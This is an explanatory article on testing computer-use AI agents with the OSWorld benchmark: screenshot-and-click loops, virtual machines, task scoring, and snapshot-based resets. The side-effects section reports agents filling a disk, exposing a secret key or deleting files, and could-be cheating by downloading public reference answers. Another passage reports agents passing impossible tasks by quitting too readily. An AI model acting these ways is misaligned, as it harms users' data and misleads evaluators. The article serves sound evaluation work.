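# Testing AI agents on real desktop operating systems: clicking from screenshots, resetting the machine, and the OSWorld benchmark

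## How a model operates a desktop, and why that is hard to test

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with the program around it, that operates software by receiving pictures of the screen and sending back clicks and keystrokes. Some agents also write code. Such an agent can in principle use any program a person can, including programs without a programming interface. Researchers measure how well agents do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used benchmark of 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, with ordinary applications such as a spreadsheet, an email program and an image editor.

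### One turn of the loop

In one OSWorld task, the agent has to duplicate the last two slides of an open presentation. The scaffold (the program that feds observations to the model and carries out its actions) captures the screen as a 1920-by-1080-pixel image and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model replies with a line of code, such as click(300, 540). The scaffold then moves the test computer's pointer to the point 300 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top, and clicks the left button. If a slide's thumbnail is at that point, the click selects it. If the thumbnail ends at pixel 290, the click lands on something else, and the model can find this out only from the next screenshot.

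The scaffold then captures the screen again, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs DONE, outputs FAIL to declare the task impossible, or runs out of turns. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 turns per task in their 2024 experiments.

Commercial systems work the same way. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a model that operates the desktop only through the developer's program. The model requests an action, such as a left click at (512, 742), and the program performs it and reports back. A single reply can hold several actions, such as a click, some typing and a request for a new screenshot. If one action fails, the program should skip the rest. After a failed click, for example, the typing would go into whatever already had keyboard focus.

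An agent can take several actions in one turn. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a successor benchmark of 108 much longer tasks from the XLANG Lab and collaborators, the best-scoring agent averaged 482 tool calls and 103 turns per task. Under the same turn limit, such an agent can take far more actions than one that acts once per turn.

Xie and colleagues describe the loop formally as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting step by step on incomplete information. It has five parts:

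- **States (S):** everything about the computer at a given moment, including files, open windows, settings and the contents of memory.
- **Observations (O):** what the agent receives, namely the instruction and some view of the screen.
- **Actions (A):** the clicks, keystrokes and other commands open to it.
- **Transitions (T):** the rule that takes a state and an action to the next state, written T: S × A → S.
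- **Reward (R):** a number from 0 to 1. In OSWorld it arrives at the end of the run. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal or for correctly declaring an impossible task impossible, in some cases a fraction for reaching part of the goal, and 0 otherwise.

Partial observability matters most in practice. A screenshot does not show the file on disk, the windows behind the front one or the contents of the clipboard. A letter can look finished on the screen while the saved copy is still the old version. To make up for this, an agent needs some memory of what it has done, and Xie and colleagues gave each model its three most recent observations and actions.

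*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train agents for phones and websites, instead writes the transition rule as a probability, so the same action in the same state may lead to different next states. On a desktop, a menu may take half a second to open on one run and two seconds on the next, so a second click that follows too quickly lands on whatever was there before. *OSWORLD 2.0* inserts a three-second pause after every action.

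### What the agent receives and what it can do

A screenshot is the simplest input. It is available for every program and close to what a person sees, but the model has to work out from pixels alone where the buttons are and what they do.

A model can read the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that operating systems maintain for assistive software such as screen readers. An entry can give an element's type (a button, a checkbox), its state (checked or unchecked) and its position, so the model can copy a coordinate instead of estimating it. But Xie and colleagues report that the raw tree runs to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. They kept only the tag, name, text, position and size of the relevant elements, and still needed about 6,000 tokens to fit 90% of single observations. Some programs also don't fill in their part of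 the tree properly. Xie and colleagues argued that agents should eventually work from screenshots alone, as every agent in *OSWORLD 2.0* does.

OSWorld agents act through pyautogui, a Python library that moves the mouse and presses keys. An agent can click with either button, drag, scroll, type and press key combinations. Because each action is a piece of Python, an agent can also put clicks inside a loop. Anthropic instead defines 17 tools, including one that returns a small region of the screen at full resolution so that the model can read small text. OpenAI supports both structured actions and code, and recommends code for its GPT-6 Astra model.

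An agent's code can move the mouse, or it can bypass the interface by, for example, opening a spreadsheet file and rewriting its cells. One OSWorld task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in a table with the value above it, and a short script can do most of that without a click. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark task by task, estimated that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal (a window for typed commands), and that in a further 30%, typed commands and scripts can replace much of the intended clicking. Across the models whose behavior *OSWORLD 2.0* analyzed, terminal commands made up 24.7% of actions and clicks 27.4%. A high score on a desktop benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that an agent gets computer work done than that it is good with a mouse.

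### Why testers use a virtual machine

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own disk, memory and operating system. It runs as a program on a real computer, called the host, and the software inside it behaves much as it would on a physical machine.

One reason to use a virtual machine is to isolate the agent. An agent with a mouse and keyboard can delete files, change passwords or install software, either by mistake or because it took text on a web page for an instruction. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* run, an agent noted that about 398 megabytes of disk space remained and then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which left no free space. That ruins a test in a virtual machine, but it could disrupt someone's work if it happened on their laptop. Anthropic advises developers to use a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, and OpenAI's *Computer use*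 guide for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, recommends an isolated browser or virtual machine.

A container is a lighter form of isolation that shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Xie and colleagues preferred virtual machines because each one runs its own kernel, so the same method can work for Windows, macOS and Linux.

The other reason is repeatability. Testers can save a virtual machine's state as a snapshot and restore it later, so every agent starts from the same desktop. They can also run many copies side by side. However, OSWorld's virtual machines connect to the internet, and restoring a snapshot does not reset websites or anything else outside the machine.

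### Recorded and live tests

Running all this machinery takes a lot of resources. A less demanding kind of test uses recordings of people doing tasks, with each screenshot saved alongside the action that followed. Researchers show a model the screenshots and check whether it predicts the recorded actions. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) notes that most work on single-step prediction uses offline tests like this, whereas completing a long task requires an environment that responds in real time.

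*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes a test that uses recorded screenshots, so no computer responds to the model's actions. At each step, the model receives the recorded history up to that point, not the history of its own actions, and proposes the next action. A program compares this proposal with the recorded action, and the test moves on to the next recorded screenshot whether or not the two match.

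Path matching, which compares an agent's actions with a recording, can penalize correct work because most tasks have several correct solutions. A person can copy a cell with a keyboard shortcut, from the Edit menu or with a right click. If the recording uses the shortcut, the other two count as errors. Harmless exploration, such as opening a menu to see what is in it, also counts against the agent. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) reports that, for this reason, human graders often give agents higher scores than path matching does.

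Yang and colleagues worked out how far a recorded score can be trusted. Let M be the chance that an agent repeats the recorded action at a recorded step, and let η be the chance that it picks a different action that would also have worked. Let H be the maximum number of steps, and let C be the largest factor by which the agent visits any situation more often than the recordings do. The probability J of completing the task live then satisfies

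J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η).

The bracket is the chance of a wrong action. Suppose H is 10, C is 1, and two agents each match the recording 90% of the time. The first picks a valid alternative in another 8% of cases, so its chance of a wrong action is 2% and the formula guarantees at least 80% success. The second is wrong whenever it departs from the recording, so its chance of a wrong action is 10% and the guaranteed success rate falls to zero. Both agents get the same score on a recorded test because it measures M but cannot measure η.

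The formula gives a worst-case bound, not a forecast, and it relies on the strong assumption that the agent never reaches a situation missing from the recordings. On a desktop, one stray click can violate that assumption. In such cases the recorded test favors the agent because it puts the model back on the correct path after every mistake, while a live agent has to deal with the dialog box it opened by accident.

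Recordings are still used because they solve real problems. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks for older users, includes a recorded portion to avoid the changing content, account states and login restrictions of real apps. Annotators recorded several valid paths per task, and the benchmark merges them into a graph so that an agent can succeed by any recorded route. This makes the test fairer, although no annotator can think of every route. Recordings also help in training. *UItron* (2025), which describes an agent for phones and computers, uses them to reward individual steps because complete successes in live environments are rare at first.

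Live tests in a web browser, several of which predate OSWorld, avoid the single-path problem but don't cover the rest of the computer. They can't include tasks such as taking an attachment from an email program, editing it in a spreadsheet and saving it to a particular folder, or changing a system setting. Xie and colleagues point out that the action sets of earlier web benchmarks also left out ordinary actions such as right-clicking, or holding Ctrl while selecting several items. When they tested people, the median OSWorld task took 112 seconds and people got 72% of the tasks right, compared with 35 seconds and 88% on a sample of 100 tasks from WebArena, a browser benchmark.

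### Clicking, restoring and judging

A live desktop test can go wrong in three ways: the agent may click the wrong spot, the tester may fail to restore the same starting state before a run, or the person or program judging the result may get it wrong.

Clicking was the obvious weakness in 2024. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs by agents built on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, often after a sensible plan. Accurate clicking depends on GUI grounding, which means finding the place on the screen that a described control or intended action refers to. Tests on still screenshots measure this skill almost in isolation by giving the model one image and one description, with one correct region to find. They don't show whether the agent would have chosen that control by itself or noticed a miss. Controlled experiments can show more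 by keeping the tasks fixed and changing one component, such as the model that picks the coordinates. If the success rate rises, the original component was holding the agent back, at least in that combination.

Resetting the machine to its starting state is an engineering problem, and the evidence consists of measurements such as how many seconds a reset takes, how much disk space it needs, and how many machines one host can run. These measurements show the time and hardware a test needs, but they are little help in judging whether the reset was complete. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OSWorld tasks rely on live data from the internet. If a site changes its layout overnight, a task can become harder or impossible even though the virtual machine has not changed.

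Judging success is hard because OSWorld scores only the final state of the machine. This allows an agent to complete a task by any path, but it also means an agent can pass without following all the instructions. Xie and colleagues describe a task that told the agent to use GIMP, the image editor, to cut a section out of a video. The agent used a command-line tool instead, which a script that inspects only the finished clip cannot detect. People can find such gaps, as well as cases where correct work fails, by auditing the tasks and scoring scripts one at a time. Audits also require judgment. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed over whether an instruction to align "the first textbox" on a slide was too ambiguous to be fair.

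Full runs test everything together and produce the percentages that companies advertise. Each percentage applies to a particular model, scaffold, turn limit and benchmark version, and a change in it does not show which of them is responsible. Hour-long workflows reveal failures that two-minute tasks can hardly show. *OSWORLD 2.0* found that agents mostly handled individual actions well but lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through and skipped checking their work. That benchmark has 108 tasks, so a single task changes the completion rate by almost a full percentage point and small gaps between agents mean little.

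## How an OSWorld task is set up, run and scored

OSWorld keeps each task in a text file that holds the instruction for the agent, the commands that prepare the machine, and the evaluator, which is the script that scores the result. Xie and colleagues illustrate the format with a bookkeeping task. The user has a spreadsheet of expenses and a set of receipt images, and wants the agent to add the recent transactions to the spreadsheet. In simplified form, the file contains:

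```
instruction    Update my bookkeeping sheet from the receipts provided.

config         download          my_bookkeeping.xlsx, receipt_0.jpeg, ...
               open              my_bookkeeping.xlsx

evaluator
  postconfig   activate_window   the spreadsheet's window, ...
  result       vm_file           my_bookkeeping.xlsx
  expected     cloud_file        my_bookkeeping_gold.xlsx
  func         compare_table
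  rules        sheet_fuzzy       Sheet1 against Sheet1, cells A1:A8, ...
```

### Preparing the machine

Before the agent begins, a program on the host starts the virtual machine from a snapshot that already contains Ubuntu and the applications. It then runs the setup commands listed under "config". For the bookkeeping task, it downloads the spreadsheet and the receipts, copies them to the virtual machine's desktop and opens the spreadsheet in LibreOffice Calc, a free program similar to Excel. The agent's first screenshot therefore shows the spreadsheet already open.

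Xie and colleagues wanted tasks to begin partway through a piece of work because that is often when people ask for help. OSWorld's documentation lists setup commands that launch a program, open web pages in browser tabs, bring a window to the front, run a script or pause for a set time. One task's setup moves an open presentation to its fifth page. Using commands also saves disk space, because each task would otherwise need its own snapshot, which would take up gigabytes.

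### Doing the task

An agent working on the bookkeeping task has to open each receipt, read it, go back to the spreadsheet and type the details into the right cells. The receipt may be out of view after the agent switches windows, so the agent has to use the amount from an earlier screenshot. Entering one amount might take a double click on the receipt, `hotkey('alt', 'tab')` to return to the spreadsheet, a click on an empty cell and `write('12.50')`.

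These actions are pyautogui functions. An agent can also press a key with keyDown and release it later with keyUp, which lets it hold Shift while it clicks.

Xie and colleagues also built computer_13, an action set that replaces free-form pyautogui code with 13 fixed types of action, such as CLICK and TYPING, each with its own parameters. They intended it for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, because a short, fixed list is easier to learn. But they mainly used pyautogui, which takes fewer tokens to describe to the model.

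OSWorld has three special actions. DONE and FAIL end the run, and WAIT leaves the machine alone until the next turn, for example while a program loads.

DONE earns nothing by itself. If an agent outputs DONE with half the receipts still to enter, the evaluator checks the half-finished spreadsheet.

### Checking the spreadsheet

After the agent finishes, OSWorld runs the "postconfig" commands, which put the machine in a state the evaluator can check. In the bookkeeping task, they bring the spreadsheet window to the front. They can also save a file, for example by sending Ctrl+S to the open program. In tasks that do this, an agent that enters everything correctly but doesn't save can still pass, although a real user might lose the work.

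OSWorld then runs functions called getters, which fetch what needs checking, such as a file, a browser setting or the text in a window. Another function, called a metric, computes the score from what the getters fetched. Here, one getter copies the agent's spreadsheet from the virtual machine to the host, and another downloads a reference spreadsheet that the task's designers filled in correctly. The metric, compare_table, compares the two.

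The rules set what compare_table checks and how strictly. The bookkeeping task uses a fuzzy rule on listed ranges of cells, so the contents can match without being identical. Two people entering the same receipt might describe the purchase in slightly different words. In another spreadsheet task, the agent has to rename a sheet, copy it and put the copy in a particular place. The rules for that task compare the sheets' names and data.

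Some tasks have several correct results. A task file can list more than one check, joined with "or" if passing any one is enough, or with "and" if the agent has to pass them all. OSWorld's documentation describes a word-processing task that accepts any of three finished documents. The designers still have to think of each acceptable result in advance.

The reward rule allows scores between 0 and 1 for partly finished work, but *OSWORLD 2.0* describes the original benchmark's scoring as pass or fail. Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that enters all but one of the receipts scores zero, the same as an agent that enters none.

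### Checks without a reference file

Many tasks don't need a reference file. In one of them, the user asks the agent to remove the cookies that Amazon has saved, which are small pieces of data that a website stores in the browser. The evaluator is much shorter:

```
cookie_data = get_cookie_data(env)
rule        = any cookie from .amazon.com
score       = is_cookie_deleted(cookie_data, rule)
```

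The getter reads the browser's stored cookies, and the metric checks whether any from Amazon remain. The agent can delete them through Chrome's settings page or another way. But this simplified check would also pass an agent that deleted every cookie and so signed the user out of other websites.

In another task, the agent must address a draft email reminder to the people who haven't paid their tuition. The message is still open, so there may be no finished file to inspect. The evaluator instead reads the recipient field from the accessibility tree, even if the agent worked only from screenshots.

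Some evaluators create the reference when they score the run. In an example from OSWorld's documentation, the task is to save a web page as a PDF with no margins. The evaluator makes its own PDF from the same address and compares it with the agent's. For facts that change, such as a researcher's citation count, a getter can look up the current value. These methods keep the reference up to date, but they work only while the website is available and the script can read it.

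### Tasks that are impossible on purpose

Thirty of the 369 tasks ask for something the software can't do. Xie and colleagues took them from real requests for features that no longer exist or that users had only imagined. The evaluator function for these tasks, `infeasible`, is empty because there is no result to inspect, so the score depends only on whether the agent outputs FAIL.

These tasks test whether an agent can recognize when a task can't be done, which is useful in an assistant. But the score doesn't show how the agent reached that conclusion. An agent that gives up at the first difficulty gets the same full marks as one that first searches every menu in an image editor. An agent that output FAIL on its first turn in every task would score 30 out of 369, or 8.1%, which is higher than most agents scored in the 2024 experiments. Xie and colleagues noticed that some agents, including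 one based on Google's Gemini-Pro, passed some impossible tasks because they gave up too readily.

The effect is larger in some parts of the benchmark. Ten of the 26 tasks for GIMP are impossible, as are five of the 23 for VS Code, a code editor. Xie and colleagues report these two programs together as the "professional" category, where an agent that always gave up would score 31%, compared with less than 2% on the 117 office tasks. A high score in the professional category is therefore hard to interpret without separate results for possible and impossible tasks.

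It can also be hard to decide whether a task is impossible. XLANG Lab, the group that maintains OSWorld, gives the example of downloading an image, which an agent can do with a browser but not inside GIMP. Some instructions did not make clear which the user meant, so an agent that used the browser could have done something useful and still scored 0.

### What the benchmark contains

The 369 tasks run on Ubuntu. Of these, 268 involve a single application or the operating system itself, and 101 involve several applications. The table shows the counts from Xie and colleagues and the kinds of evidence their evaluators use.

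| Application | Tasks | Impossible tasks | What the evaluators mainly check |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Ubuntu itself | 24 | 5 | System settings and files |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 1 | The saved spreadsheet |
| LibreOffice Impress (presentations) | 47 | 0 | The saved presentation |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 23 | 1 | The saved document |
| Chrome (web browser) | 46 | 3 | Browser data, settings and open pages |
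| GIMP (image editor) | 26 | 10 | Finished images and configuration files |
| VS Code (code editor) | 23 | 5 | Edited files and program settings |
| VLC (media player) | 17 | 3 | Playback, settings and output files |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 1 | Account files and the message window |
| Several applications | 101 | 1 | A mixture of the above |
| **Total** | **369** | **30** | |

Eight of OSWorld's 369 tasks use Google Drive, and their setup can fail when, for example, the tester's IP address changes. According to OSWorld's project page, testers can configure these tasks by hand or leave them out, but should say which they did. This is why some results cover only 361 tasks.

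The benchmark has 302 different starting states and 134 evaluation functions, so some tasks share a starting state and many share a function. Nine computer science students took more than three months and about 1,800 hours to create the tasks, starting states and functions. They spent 650 hours on single-application tasks, 750 on multi-application tasks and 400 on checking. Excluding checking, that averages roughly two and a half hours per single-application task and seven and a half per multi-application task.

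The students looked for tasks in software manuals, online forums, video tutorials and similar places, and chose them partly by views and votes. They kept some of the informal wording, such as "idk how to get it back please help" in a task about a panel the user has closed. Tasks that use several applications were harder to find, so the students made up many of these. They also took 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks. For each task, two people who had not written it then tried to complete it, and the team used their attempts to correct unclear instructions and faulty scoring.

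Most of the tasks are short. According to an analysis by Abhyankar and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI, the median task requires at least six actions, counting clicks, text entries and keyboard commands. About 12% of tasks require more than 20, and one, which involves grading multiple-choice exams, requires 104. An agent that performed only one action per turn could not finish those longer tasks within the 15 turns that Xie and colleagues allowed. It would have to combine several actions in one reply or write code that took fewer steps.

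Xie and colleagues chose Ubuntu largely because anyone can distribute it and its free applications. Apple's license forbids running macOS on other companies' machines, and Windows and Microsoft Office require paid licenses. The team also adapted 43 of the Ubuntu tasks for Windows, of which 27 each use one Microsoft Office program and 16 use several applications. These Windows tasks are for analysis and don't count toward the benchmark's 369 tasks. Users have to supply their own license to run them.

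OSWorld mostly uses Linux, which far fewer people use than Windows, so it doesn't closely match the computers in most offices. Epoch AI doubts this matters much, since some training carries over between operating systems. It suggests OSWorld could understate what agents can do on Windows if developers train them mainly on more popular software.

### The human baseline

To find out how hard the tasks are for people, Xie and colleagues gave them to university computer science students. The students had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the particular software before. They completed 267 of the 369 tasks correctly (72.36%). Their median time per task was 111.94 seconds, although a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more.

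The students did about equally well in every category, from 70.51% on the tasks for Chrome, VLC and Thunderbird to 75% on those for Ubuntu itself. Their success varied much more with time:

| Time people took | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---:|
| Up to 1 minute | 84.91% |
| 1 to 3 minutes | 81.08% |
| More than 3 minutes | 49.57% |

Xie and colleagues grouped the tasks in this table by how long people took, so a short task could land in the slowest group because someone got stuck. The table therefore doesn't show that longer work is necessarily harder. Epoch AI expects that many of the long times came from students learning an unfamiliar program, such as GIMP.

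The 72.36% figure reflects how well capable newcomers did without practice. Someone who edits images in GIMP every day would probably do better on the GIMP tasks than a student who had never opened it, but the study didn't test people with that experience.

The human score isn't an upper limit either. Xie and colleagues did not analyze why people failed, but Epoch AI assumes that the causes included ambiguous instructions, a lack of motivation and invalid tasks. If a script expects the wrong answer, people and agents who do the task correctly both fail. Correcting the script could raise both scores without any change in ability.

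Agents have since passed the human figure. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports a score of 83.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the benchmark. The students worked on the original version, and the 2025 repair changed most of the instructions and evaluators, so the 11-point difference isn't a direct comparison. The agent's result does show that scores above the low seventies are possible.

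### Damage that the score leaves out

An agent that enters every receipt correctly in the bookkeeping spreadsheet and then deletes the user's receipt images still gets full marks, because the evaluator compares only the spreadsheets. Even an evaluator that compared every file at the end of the run could miss harm outside the virtual machine, such as an email sent to the wrong person.

Xie and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluators mostly check for the requested result and do little to detect unnecessary, damaging actions. They had not found an efficient way to detect side effects on a complete computer, where an agent can change many things. They saw no harmful behavior in their own experiments, but attributed this to the limited abilities of the agents they tested in 2024.

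More capable agents have caused harmful side effects in tests. *OSWORLD 2.0* added separate checks for side effects to some of its tasks. For example, an agent might upload a software project to GitLab, a site for sharing code, and expose a secret key stored in one of the project's files. If the task checked only that the project was uploaded, the agent would pass.

Final-state scoring also doesn't show whether the agent did the work itself. OSWorld's reference files are public and its virtual machines have internet access, so an agent could in principle download the finished spreadsheet and save it under the right name. Epoch AI knew of no case of this happening.

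Testers can add a check for each kind of harm they think of, such as missing receipts. But *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues that people writing scoring criteria before a run often can't anticipate unrequested actions, such as adding an extra item to a shopping cart or signing the user up for a service. It recommends a separate review of the whole run to look for them. Under its scheme, an unrequested side effect almost always makes the outcome a failure. It also lowers a separate score for how the agent worked, by an amount that depends on how serious the effect was.

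## Restoring the machine: snapshots, setup scripts and their cost

An agent that finishes OSWorld's bookkeeping task leaves behind an edited spreadsheet, open windows and perhaps a few changed settings. If the next agent started from there, it would find the receipts already entered. Testers therefore return the computer to a defined starting state before every run. This step, called a state reset, relies mostly on snapshots.

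### What a snapshot saves

A virtual machine's disk is an ordinary file on the host, divided into small blocks. After a tester takes a snapshot, the virtualization software typically leaves that file unchanged and writes all later changes to a second file, called an overlay. If the agent saves a spreadsheet that occupies ten blocks, the new versions of those blocks go into the overlay and the old versions stay in the original file. Whenever the machine reads a block, the software looks in the overlay first and uses the original file if the block isn't there.

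To restore the snapshot, the software discards the overlay and starts an empty one. This requires no record of what the agent did, so a changed setting in a hidden file disappears as reliably as a new folder on the desktop. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of workflows in legacy software, resets Windows this way. Every run starts from the same base image, the stored disk of a prepared machine, and the benchmark discards the overlay after scoring.

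A disk snapshot contains nothing that exists only in memory, such as an unsaved paragraph or the position of a cursor. After restoring one, the tester has to boot the machine and open the right programs. A live snapshot also saves the memory and the state of the processor and of virtual devices such as the display and network card. After the tester restores it, the machine continues from the instruction where it stopped, with the same windows open and the same half-typed sentence.

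Live snapshots are large. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Lite*, an open platform for developing computer-use agents, note that OSWorld's virtual machine has 4 GB of memory, and a live snapshot may have to store most of it. Programs can also malfunction when resumed, for example because they rely on a connection that a server closed hours ago. *SWE-Residual* (2026), which tests coding agents on work that an earlier agent left unfinished, saves a container's running processes along with its files. Some of these saved states include a virtual machine, so after restoring them, the researchers check that the virtual machine and other necessary services still work.

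### Sharing one disk among many machines

With copy-on-write, many test machines can share one base image. They read the same stored blocks, and the software copies a block only when a machine changes it. This saves a lot of space because test machines have the same operating system and applications and differ only in a few documents and settings.

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the saving from copy-on-write in *OSGym*, a system for running large numbers of desktops. They used a server with 128 virtual machines, each with a 24 GB disk. Full copies needed 3.1 TB in total and took 30 seconds per machine to prepare. With copy-on-write, the disks needed 366 GB in total, or about 2.9 GB each, and each disk was ready in 0.8 seconds, though the machine still had to boot.

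Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a controlled experiment with *CUA-Sandbox*, another system for running many test environments. Using a 3.6 GB database from a shopping website, they removed copy-on-write and left the rest of the system unchanged. The time to create a new environment rose from 0.07 to 5.5 seconds, and the extra storage rose from 0.11 MiB to 3.67 GiB.

The saving in disk space shrinks as the machines write more data. If 128 machines each download the same 2 GB video for a task, the copies take up 256 GB.

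### Three ways to reset a machine

Testers can resume a live snapshot, boot from a clean disk or run a script that undoes the changes.

| Method | Time | Storage | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume a live snapshot | No boot, but the software has to load the saved memory | Often gigabytes for each saved state | Files, open programs and unsaved work |
| Boot from a clean disk | About 30 seconds on the desktops described below | One shared base image, plus each machine's changes | Everything on the disk, with programs closed |
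| Undo changes by script | Depends on the script, but usually needs no boot | Very little | Whatever the script's author thought to include |

For the second method, Zhou and colleagues started OSWorld's virtual machine 20 times and measured a median of 29.3 seconds, including booting, preparing a simple task and taking the first screenshot. At that speed, resetting the machine for all 369 tasks, one after another, would take about three hours.

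*AndroidWorld* (2024) is a benchmark of 116 phone tasks. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), its tasks have their own setup code, which can clear an app's database and insert the entries the task needs. AndroidWorld also sets the phone's clock to 15:34 UTC on October 15, 2023 before each task, so that "tomorrow" in an instruction always refers to the same date. It fills in names, dates and other details at random, but from a fixed seed, so a tester can reproduce the task.

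This works partly because the designers chose apps that keep their data on the phone and need no login, and fixed the versions of the open-source ones. Even so, a script that clears the calendar doesn't reset a display setting that the agent changed during the task. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* also points out that AndroidWorld has no automated check that every randomly generated task is possible.

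Other phone benchmarks restore snapshots instead. *MAS-Bench* (2025) keeps one snapshot of the whole phone for all its tasks, which avoids extra storage for each task. *SPA-Bench* (2024), which also uses snapshots, estimates that a computer with 24 processor cores and 64 GB of memory can run up to eight simulated phones at once.

### Why OSWorld combines a snapshot with scripts

OSWorld combines a shared snapshot with setup commands to save disk space. Xie and colleagues point out that a separate snapshot for every task would store a lot of unnecessary information about the machine's hardware state.

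If each of the benchmark's 302 starting states needed its own 4 GB snapshot, about the size of the machine's memory, the snapshots would take up about 1.2 TB. The shared approach needs one image, currently about 25 GB, plus the spreadsheets, pictures and other files that the tasks use. Compression could shrink the snapshots, but together they would probably still be many times larger than the shared image.

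Scripts are also easier to maintain. To fix a fault in an installed program, the maintainers can change one image. With 302 live snapshots, they would have to rebuild each one that contained the program.

Other benchmarks use similar combinations. *Spider2-V* (2024), which tests agents on data science and engineering work, starts from a stored snapshot and then transfers files, opens programs, runs scripts, controls a browser or sends commands to online services. Some of its tasks need a cloud account, so part of the reset takes place outside the virtual machine. macOSWorld, a benchmark for Apple computers, groups its tasks by starting snapshot. *MMSkills* (2026), a study that used 143 of those tasks, lists 112 that start from one snapshot and 31 from another.

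### Setup commands that run too early

A live snapshot could store a document with the cursor already on line 9. OSWorld instead uses setup scripts to move the cursor there, and one of them often moved it too early.

In one OSWorld task, the agent has to insert a picture from the desktop at the cursor's position in a document. The setup opens the document in LibreOffice Writer and presses the down arrow eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to move the cursor from line 1 to line 9. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which describes the repair of the benchmark, explains that Writer has to be fully loaded before the presses begin. But the command that opened the document didn't wait for that. If Writer was still loading, the key presses had no effect and the cursor stayed on line 1. An agent that put the picture at the cursor would then fail, because the expected result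 has it on line 9.

This kind of fault depends on the computer's speed. Writer might load in time on a fast machine but not on a slow one, so the same agent could get different scores on each. XLANG Lab called it seemingly absurd that evaluation results correlate with machine performance. It changed the command that opens files so that the next step waits for it to finish, and it adjusted the pauses between steps for different types of cloud machine. Waiting for the program is safer than a fixed pause, which may be too short on a slower machine.

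Setup can also fail before any program opens. OSWorld originally stored its task files on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked all downloads when too many people requested them. XLANG Lab moved the files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models.

*Windows AgentArena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adapted OSWorld's format to Windows and has similar weaknesses. The setup for one task starts the VLC media player and then clicks at a fixed point on the screen, which does nothing useful if VLC hasn't opened yet. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) found that 10% to 30% of Windows AgentArena's tasks started incorrectly, depending on the hardware. The causes included unstable network connections, programs that didn't open and slow machines.

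He and colleagues added a check before the agent begins. Fixed rules and a language model inspect the starting state, and if something is wrong, the system restarts the setup up to three times. This cut the setup failure rate to below 5%. A full run of their revised 141-task benchmark could still have up to seven faulty starts, compared with 14 to 42 at the earlier rates. Counting those as the agent's failures understates what the agent can do.

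### From VMware to Docker to the cloud

Even without the resets, a full run takes a long time because the agent has to wait for a model's reply at every step. Bonatti and colleagues estimated that many benchmark tasks take 10 to 20 steps of 10 to 30 seconds each. At 15 steps of 20 seconds, a task takes five minutes, and OSWorld's 369 tasks would take almost 31 hours one after another. To finish sooner, testers have to run several machines at once. They can't speed up the computer's clock, as they can in a physics simulation, because an operating system runs many processes that aren't synchronized.

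OSWorld first used VMware, a commercial program for running virtual machines. The maintainers distributed a disk file and a configuration file, and VMware saved a snapshot on the tester's computer during the first run. In principle, testers could run several machines in parallel, but XLANG Lab found that VMware used too much of a personal computer's resources and that runs took too long. VMware also became harder to download after Broadcom bought it.

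In the summer of 2024, the team added support for running QEMU, an open-source program that also runs virtual machines, inside Docker containers. Docker packages QEMU with its settings so that testers can start many copies in the same way. Each copy still runs a complete virtual machine with its own operating system. A single server could then run 8 or even 16 desktops at once, depending on its memory and processing power. Each OSWorld machine gets 4 GB of memory and four processor cores, so 16 machines could use up to 64 GB and 64 cores.

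The method also needs access to the processor's virtualization features. Zhou and colleagues note that shared and cloud computers often don't provide this access. As a result, a tester may be unable to use the method on a rented server, even a powerful one.

Bonatti and colleagues had meanwhile spread Windows Agent Arena across many rented machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and cut a full run to about 20 minutes. XLANG Lab followed their example on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, where it can run up to 50 desktops at once. Dividing the 31 hours in the earlier example among 50 machines gives about 37 minutes. Xie and colleagues state on OSWorld's project page that a full evaluation now takes less than an hour.

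### The minute-long wait for LibreOffice

The move to AWS introduced a new delay. When AWS creates a disk from a stored snapshot, the machine can start before all the data has arrived. AWS fetches each remaining block when the machine first reads it, which is called lazy loading. Opening LibreOffice requires reading many program files, so the machine waited for one block after another to cross the network. XLANG Lab found that the first launch took a minute.

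This delay is a bigger problem on a test machine than on a personal computer, where the blocks stay on the disk and the second launch is faster. A test machine gets a new disk at every reset, so almost every launch is a first launch. The delay also makes timing faults more likely. A setup script that allows ten seconds for LibreOffice to open would send its next command 50 seconds too early.

XLANG Lab reduced the image from 50 to 25 GB and adjusted how many read and write operations the disk could perform per second. A smaller image has less data to transfer, and a faster disk delivers that data sooner. The smaller image also cost less to store.

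### Windows and macOS

Windows Agent Arena runs Windows 11 in QEMU inside Docker. Microsoft's licensing terms prohibit distributing a ready-made image, so each tester downloads a trial version of Windows and runs scripts that install and configure everything. Laboratories that build their images at different times may therefore start from slightly different disks.

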